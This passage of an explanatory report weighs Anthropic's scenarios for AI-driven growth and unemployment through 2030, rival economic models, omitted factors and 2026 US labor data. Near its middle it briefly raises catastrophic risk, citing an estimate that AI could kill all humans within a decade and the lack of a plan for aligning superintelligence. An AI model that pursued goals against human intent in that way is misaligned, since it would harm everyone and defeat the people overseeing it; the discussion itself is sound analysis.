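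That version has no investment. When Imas adds it at a constant 15 percent of output, GDP falls further, to about 37. To keep GDP at 100, companies would have to invest more than half of output. A labor share of 5 percent is far below anything in Anthropic's scenarios, but GDP still falls by about 31 percent in the same calculation with the extreme scenario's 45.2 percent. This is close to the 27 percent from the other model, and it too applies only if nothing makes up for the missing spending.

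Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. His worst case combines nearly complete automation, owners who have nothing more they want to buy, interest rates that can't fall far enough and a government that does nothing. He most doubts that people will run out of things to want, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games. But he expects weak demand to hold growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

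He also reviews a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the problem is the opposite, too little saving. Young people's savings from their wages fund the country's capital, so when automation lowers wages, the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent but ends up 4.2 percent below its starting point. With a higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it has little bearing on 2030, but it shows that more spending isn't always the solution.

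### Which replies hold up

The trading firm Citadel Securities answered the Citrini memo within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which relies on the accounting identity that GDP equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports. A surge in productivity therefore can't raise measured output while total spending collapses. A lasting contraction requires labor income to fall with no compensating increase in investment, government transfers or foreign demand.

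The identity is true by definition, and it exposes a weakness in the memo's claim, made in the middle of a recession, that the output "is still there". But it allows output and spending to fall together, which is what happens in the memo from 2027 on. Lichtenberg's headline, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), is therefore too strong. The identity is a stronger objection to the combination in the Euronews headline, because if demand failed, the country could still have the mass unemployment but not the growth.

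The stronger reply is that investment is also demand. The extreme scenario requires about $66 trillion of extra capital by 2030, or $19 trillion a year, which is more than twice the $8.7 trillion a year that needs a buyer. If that investment went ahead, the country would be short of workers and materials rather than customers. Much of the equipment might be imported, which would support foreign factories instead of American ones, but a general lack of demand would still be unlikely.

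Fornaro and Wolf's model has similar timing. The interest rate that keeps everyone employed rises at first, because companies are investing heavily to automate, and falls below its old level only when the investment boom ends. So weak demand looks like a bigger danger after 2030 than before, unless the boom fails to happen. It might fail if investors doubt that anyone will buy what the new machines make, or if companies can't build fast enough. Fornaro and Wolf note that if the costs of adjusting investment are high enough, the required interest rate falls from the start.

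Such doubts would be reasonable if capital owners were satiated. The investment reply would then fail, because new fishing nets are worthless when nobody wants more fish. But workers in the extreme scenario still earn as much in total as they would without AI, so companies would have plenty of customers with unmet wants. Satiation would be a problem if labor's share of income were near 5 percent, but in this scenario it is about 45 percent.

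A central bank can make borrowing cheaper, which encourages investment and consumption. When it does so in Fornaro and Wolf's model, the same AI produces a boom. But in the boom's first phase, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Dollar wages fall slowly, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept either inflation or unemployment. Inflation would also help in Anthropic's model, where knowledge workers' unemployment is lower the faster their real pay falls.

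This reply fails when interest rates are already near zero. Central banks can't push them much lower, because people would hold cash instead. Rates on safe bonds can reach zero while capital still earns a good return. In the working paper's example, bonds pay 5 percentage points less than capital, and the economy eventually gets stuck with rates at zero and output below potential. Citrini Research goes further and argues that rate cuts can't help, because they don't change the fact that an AI agent does a $180,000 manager's work for $200 a month. Rate cuts wouldn't bring back the manager's old job, but cheaper credit could still create demand for other work.

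Government spending, such as a transfer to people who will spend it, raises sales even when interest rates are zero and capital owners already have all they want to buy. If machines are idle, the extra spending also increases production with little inflation. Fornaro and Wolf favor employment subsidies, paid for by a tax on capital owners, because the subsidies make workers cheaper to hire and also raise their income. Such subsidies encourage investment in a slump but discourage it when everyone already has work, since the central bank then has to raise rates.

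The obstacle is political. In the Citrini memo, federal revenue runs 12 percent below projections because most of it comes from taxes on people's work, and the parties argue over transfers while the recession deepens. Yet the memo notes that the government freely accepted deficits of 15 percent during the pandemic. A deep, lasting slump would require investment to stall, interest rates to hit zero and Congress to do very little, all at once, while a shorter one would require only a slow response.

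### Which way the other omissions point

Anthropic's economists list several more things that the model leaves out. Compared with the published extreme scenario, each would probably change the results for 2030 like this:

| Left out of the model | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in robotics | Higher | Higher |
| Policy responses | Higher or lower | Probably lower |
| Financial disruption | Lower | Higher |
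| Spending on data-center construction | Higher at first | Lower at first |
| Limits on AI development | Lower | Lower |
| Catastrophic risk | Lower | Higher, if the economy still functions |

Robots would close off the physical work that the scenario leaves open to displaced workers. A robot that could install wiring or lift patients would compete with the people already in those jobs and those trying to enter them. Output would grow faster because building sites and hospitals would no longer be bottlenecks. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek expects self-replicating robots to devalue physical labor soon after AI devalues mental work.

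Wages are harder to predict. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* finds that if machines did all production, workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output. Their pay could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources were. The effect by 2030 would probably be modest, because companies would first have to build many robots.

The model also leaves out improvements in work that machines did before 2024. Such improvements would raise growth. They would also raise the labor share, because companies would spend less on machine work overall.

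Government policy could change the results in either direction. Stimulus during a slump would raise both output and employment. Rules that slowed layoffs would save jobs but reduce growth somewhat, and heavy taxes on capital could reduce the investment the scenario depends on. Unemployment of 12 percent would put any government under great pressure to act, so its response would more likely reduce unemployment than increase it. Retraining programs, for instance, would make it easier for workers to change occupation, which also raises GDP in the model.

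Financial trouble could come from AI that succeeds or from AI that disappoints. Citrini Research describes the first kind. Lenders have financed software companies assuming that customers will keep renewing their subscriptions, but AI lets customers leave. Life insurers hold many of these loans, so the losses reach ordinary households' savings. The trouble then spreads to mortgages as reliable borrowers lose the incomes on which they borrowed, whereas in 2008 many of the loans were bad from the day banks made them. With 18 percent of knowledge workers unemployed, as in the extreme scenario, a wave of missed mortgage payments would be hard to avoid.

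Gizmodo raised the second kind, a bursting AI bubble, and criticized Anthropic for leaving it out. If investors lost faith in AI, companies would cancel data centers and the economy could fall into recession. But AI would then replace fewer people, and many of those laid off could return to similar jobs once the economy recovered. Unemployment might be as high as in the extreme scenario for a while, but almost none of the scenario's other features would be present.

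The model counts a data center as capital once it is built but leaves out the boost to spending during construction. Several reviewers asked Anthropic to make this clearer. Big technology companies' planned investment for 2026 is already about 2 percent of GDP, and it gives work to electricians, builders and equipment makers. While workers are available, this spending raises output and employment above the model's figures, though the boost stops growing when the spending does. In the later years of the extreme scenario, when builders are scarce, more construction spending would mostly raise prices and wages.

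Shortages of chips and electricity would make both 15 percent growth and mass unemployment less likely. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026), an analysis for Citadel Securities, argues that these shortages, rather than AI models' abilities, will limit AI. It claims that the computing power a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much. That would make it expensive to replace people in the most demanding jobs. Anthropic's model can't show such a shortage directly, because it treats computers, trucks and office buildings as one kind of capital with one price. Users have to lower AI's reach or adoption by hand, as they would for a law or an agreement between companies that slowed AI development.

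The model also leaves out how expected growth affects saving. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so they demand a higher return for saving. Korinek and colleagues write that including this could raise the return on capital substantially, and they plan to add it. The higher return would keep interest rates away from zero, which makes a shortage of demand less likely. But lower saving would make capital scarcer, and so reduce growth and average pay.

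Gizmodo's main complaint was that the model has no outcome in which everybody dies. The day before Anthropic published the model, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic hadn't addressed this. That isn't quite fair, since the technical report and the explorer page both list catastrophic risk among the model's omissions, though neither gives an estimate of that risk.

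Lesser disasters, such as a major cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, would lower output and put people out of work. Extinction would leave no economy to measure, so the published figures apply only to futures in which it doesn't happen. Leaving out catastrophes matters most for the extreme scenario, which has the fastest growth but is also the one in which a catastrophe is most likely to prevent that growth. This is because the scenario probably requires AI that improves itself, and Hubinger said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning for making AI far more capable than people act as people intend.

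## What the economic data show so far

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. Neither figure helps much in choosing between Anthropic's three scenarios, because all three imply almost the same economy for 2026.

### Why calm data fit every scenario

Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios with the same reach and adoption, and the differences in the other inputs have little effect while AI performs only 1.4 percent of the economy's task instances. GDP differs across the scenarios by at most a few tenths of a percent before mid-2026.

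The effect on jobs is just as small. With the mid-2026 inputs, the model implies that AI has reduced employers' demand for knowledge workers by about 0.3 percent in the modest scenario and 0.8 percent in the extreme one. About 104 million Americans do knowledge work, so that is roughly 300,000 to 800,000 jobs, spread over several years. The government's household survey can't reliably detect a monthly change in total employment smaller than about 650,000.

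The economists describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted, although people use AI far more than they did. They say this could mean that the effects will stay small, as in the modest scenario, or that a much larger change has only just begun. Existing institutions would need few changes in the first case, but in the second the country may need new ways of distributing income.

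Someone who gave the extreme scenario a 10 percent chance in the summer should therefore still give it about 10 percent after six months of low unemployment. Low unemployment is, however, evidence against faster scenarios, in which AI would already have put millions of people out of work.

### The latest official figures

The model's two groups of workers match the occupational groups in the official statistics, so their unemployment rates can be compared directly. In October, 2.1 percent of management and professional workers and 4.1 percent of sales and office workers were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The combined rate for knowledge workers was 2.7 percent.

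| | Model, without AI | Latest official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 4.0 (November) |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.7 (October) |
| Unemployment, all other workers, percent | 5.4 | 4.8 (October) |
| GDP growth, percent per year | 2.0 | 4.3 (third quarter) |
| Productivity growth, percent per year | 1.7 | 2.1 (year to third quarter) |

Unemployment among all workers looks slightly higher than normal in this table, probably because the official rate includes people looking for their first job, who have no previous occupation and so belong to neither of the model's groups. Without them, the October rate would have been about 3.5 percent. The October rates for the two groups are also not seasonally adjusted, and unemployment is usually lower in the fall than in early spring.

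Comparing the same month in two years avoids the seasonal problem. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026), unemployment among knowledge workers rose from 2.8 percent in March 2025 to 3.0 percent in March 2026, while the rate for all other workers stayed at 5.5 percent. The model predicts a change in this direction, but this one is too small to mean much. Knowledge workers' share of employment rose from 62.7 to 63.0 percent over the same year, and by October it was 63.3 percent. In the extreme scenario, it falls to about 53 percent by 2030.

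Nobody can make the same comparison for October, because the federal government was shut down in October 2025 and collected no household data.

### Is growth already speeding up?

Growth in the third quarter was almost twice the second quarter's 2.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Taken alone, the third-quarter figure fits the extreme scenario best. The model's equations imply growth at an annual rate of roughly 4 percent in the second half of 2026 in that scenario, a little under 3 percent in the substantial one, and slightly over 2 percent in the modest one.

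But quarterly growth varies far more than that, so one strong quarter is well within the usual range. Growth was 0.1 percent at the start of 2025, 4 percent the next quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of the year (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, driven by software and the construction of AI infrastructure. Spending on a data center in the United States adds to GDP immediately, even if the AI that will run there turns out to be useless. Anthropic's model leaves out this construction boom. Third-quarter growth is therefore good evidence that companies are investing in AI, but much weaker evidence that AI is already making the economy more productive.

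The boom also shows up in construction jobs. In the year to October, contractors that do specialized work, such as wiring and plumbing, on nonresidential buildings added about 101,000 jobs, or 3.5 percent. Contractors that do such work on homes cut about 36,000.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better test. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Three weeks after that estimate came out, the government raised its GDP figure by almost a percentage point, so the next productivity estimate may well exceed 4 percent. In manufacturing, however, productivity rose by only 0.3 percent. Over a full year, overall productivity rose by only 2.1 percent, about the average since the Second World War, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity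 up 2.1 percent*.

Pay is doing worse than in any of the three published scenarios. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Real pay therefore fell by about 0.7 percent, whereas in the model it grows by 1.67 percent a year even without AI. Inflation is the obvious explanation, but companies' labor costs per unit of output also fell in the third quarter while prices rose, so workers' share of income has probably dropped below the second quarter's record low. That share falls in all three scenarios, although its decline began long before AI.

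### One weak month for jobs

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes this as a sign that companies may be slowing hiring because of high interest rates and inflation. The unemployment rate still fell, because fewer people were working or looking for work. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year.

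Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", since an economy can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. The labor economist Guy Berger regards the lost jobs as ordinary month-to-month noise. He doubts that the labor force is really shrinking yet, and expects unemployment to keep falling while employment grows slowly (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). When few people join the labor force, even a small number of new jobs can reduce unemployment.

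The data so far do not look like the beginning of mass displacement. In October, 1.73 million unemployed people had lost their jobs permanently, slightly fewer than in June. Professional and business services, which employs many knowledge workers, has added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

The information industry, which includes software publishers, web hosting and broadcasting, is the main exception. It lost 23,000 jobs in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — August 2026* (2026). Over the previous year it had lost an average of 8,000 a month, or more than 3 percent of its jobs a year. In October, 6.4 percent of its workers were unemployed, the highest rate of any major industry. AI may well have contributed to the losses, since programmers use it more than almost anyone. But the industry also employs many people in publishing and broadcasting,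 where jobs were disappearing before language models existed.

### What studies of exposed jobs have found

A large effect on a small group may not show up in national statistics, so researchers compare workers whose jobs AI can affect with workers whose jobs it can't.

In a July 2026 synthesis drawing on official labor data and 18 months of research at Anthropic, Peter McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers in exposed jobs, which he defined as jobs with many tasks that Claude automates. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also noted that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people and that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades.

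But McCrory found that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year. This agrees with the best-known study of the subject, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, first published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers up to July 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Pay had hardly changed.

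The Stanford economists compared occupations within the same company, so a firm that cut all its staff equally would not affect their result. The 13 percent figure is relative, though, so part of the gap could come from growth in the less exposed jobs.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had practically no effect on workers' earnings or hours. In 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the chatbots arrived. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the data ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than about 1 percent.

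Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed, citing Humlum and Vestergaard as well as Azar and colleagues (2025). Employers can lower starting wages without cutting current employees' pay, so if AI reduced demand for knowledge workers, the pay offered to new hires would probably fall well before average pay did. The Apollo study found slower real wage growth but no loss of jobs in occupations with heavy AI use, which is consistent with such an early effect on pay.

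### Why the studies disagree

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies cover different age groups. About 14.7 million Americans aged 20 to 24 have jobs. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 13 percent decline in their employment would mean fewer than 400,000 lost jobs, or about 0.2 percent of total employment. A study of workers of all ages could easily miss a decline that small.

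McCrory's measure also misses graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who wanted to become a programmer but never got a first job does not raise unemployment among programmers. Stanford's payroll data do reflect this, because the company that would have hired the graduate employs one fewer young programmer. In October, 769,000 people were looking for their first job.

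The comparison group explains more of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard compared AI users with other people in the same occupations. If AI led Danish companies to hire fewer programmers of every kind, users and nonusers would be affected equally, and the comparison would show no effect. The Stanford study compares occupations with each other, which would reveal such a decline, but anything else that happened to exposed occupations at the same time could distort its result.

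Higher interest rates are the factor most likely to distort these data. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Comparing jobs within the same company controls for a general hiring freeze, but not for a decision to stop recruiting junior programmers in particular because long projects had become expensive to finance. Interest rates are less able to explain the difference between jobs where AI automates work and jobs where it assists workers, so AI is plausibly part of the cause.

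Researchers also measure exposure in different ways. McCrory's measure is based on what people actually use Claude for. AI can't displace many people from jobs where hardly anyone uses it, even if researchers rate its potential there highly.

The studies' data also end at different times. The Danish surveys are from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common, and Stanford's first results stop in July 2025. Of the three, only McCrory's synthesis includes data from 2026. The Danish result still helps show how slowly early chatbots affected pay, but it is weak evidence about agents that finish a day's work by themselves.

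Fewer jobs for young people would be an early sign of the extreme scenario, in which employers at first reduce their staff by hiring less. The same decline could happen in the modest scenario if AI took over some junior work and then had little further effect. The Stanford result therefore makes it more likely that AI is already replacing some workers, but it does not show how far this will go.

### Signals to watch before 2028

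Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, its use and its effects on productivity are growing. The technical report contains detailed results only for 2030, but its equations give a rough picture of the start of 2028:

| Start of 2028, rough estimates | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instances AI performs, percent | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
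| GDP growth during 2027, percent | 2.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Labor share, change since mid-2026, points | −0.1 | −1 | −3 |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers, percent | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5 to 6 |

At that point the extreme scenario would be easy to distinguish from the modest and substantial ones, which would still look much alike. If the economy grew by 2 percent in 2027 and unemployment among knowledge workers stayed at 3 percent, the extreme scenario would be very unlikely to happen by 2030, though it might still happen later.

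The signals should appear roughly in this order:

1. **Use of AI at work.** This has to come first, because AI that nobody uses can't affect output or jobs. At the start of 2028, adoption is 25 percent in the extreme scenario and still below 14 percent in the modest one. Surveys that count companies using AI are too crude to show the difference, so statisticians would need to ask how much of the work AI does.
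2. **Hiring in knowledge occupations.** Recent graduates would notice the drop in openings first, followed by anyone changing jobs, while people who stayed in their jobs might notice nothing.
3. **Pay for new hires.** Starting wages for accountants and programmers would fall behind those for electricians and care workers. If pay for both groups slowed equally, AI would be an unlikely cause.
4. **Productivity.** In the extreme scenario, output per worker would grow by more than 5 percent in 2027. Several quarters in a row at that rate, in many industries and without a recession, would be hard to explain in any other way.
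5. **The gap in unemployment.** Knowledge workers normally have much lower unemployment than other workers. In the extreme scenario, the two rates would be about equal around the start of 2028, and the knowledge workers' rate would then be higher.
6. **Layoffs.** Companies would begin to dismiss large numbers of knowledge workers during 2028.

The second signal, slower hiring, may already be visible among young workers, and the latest quarterly productivity figures are compatible with the fourth. Slower hiring is a weak signal on its own, but a much stronger one if AI use is rising quickly and productivity is growing in the same occupations, because bad business alone gives a company no reason to become more productive.

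### What could hide the signals

An ordinary recession would raise unemployment and reduce growth regardless of AI's effects. It could be mistaken for the start of mass unemployment caused by AI, or for evidence that AI had failed to deliver 15 percent growth. The gap in unemployment between office workers and builders and factory workers would help identify the cause. Recessions usually widen this gap because they hit builders and factory workers harder, whereas AI narrows it in Anthropic's scenarios.

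This test would fail if the recession began in the technology industry. If investors lost faith in AI and software companies laid off staff, unemployment among knowledge workers would rise much as it does in the extreme scenario. Use of AI would then be a better guide, because it would probably stall in a bust but keep rising if AI was replacing people. Productivity is less reliable because it can also rise in a downturn. It rose sharply in 2009, when companies cut workers' hours faster than output fell.

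Rising interest rates could cause similar but milder confusion. Brown suggests that strong growth and persistent inflation may give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. Companies would then probably hire fewer people, and young workers would again be among the first to suffer, with or without AI.

Data center construction can make economic growth look healthy even if AI adds little to productivity. Inflation can also hide falling demand for knowledge workers. With prices rising by almost 4 percent a year, workers who get small raises still lose real pay, so more of AI's effect would appear in pay and less in unemployment.

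The unemployment rate may also stay low because people leave the labor force. Between August 2025 and August 2026, it fell from 4.3 to 4.1 percent, while the share of adults with a job fell from 59.6 to 59.1 percent. An aging population explains at least part of the drop in the share with a job. Retirement hardly affects that share among people of prime working age, so the prime-age figure is the better one to watch. Berger puts it at 80.7 percent in November, unchanged from October.

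The first published figures are often wrong. The government first reported that employers cut 23,000 jobs in July 2026, then a month later changed this to a gain of 21,000. In November it raised its job figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, and in December it lowered those for September and October by 78,000. A real turning point in 2027 might not be clear until several months after it happened.
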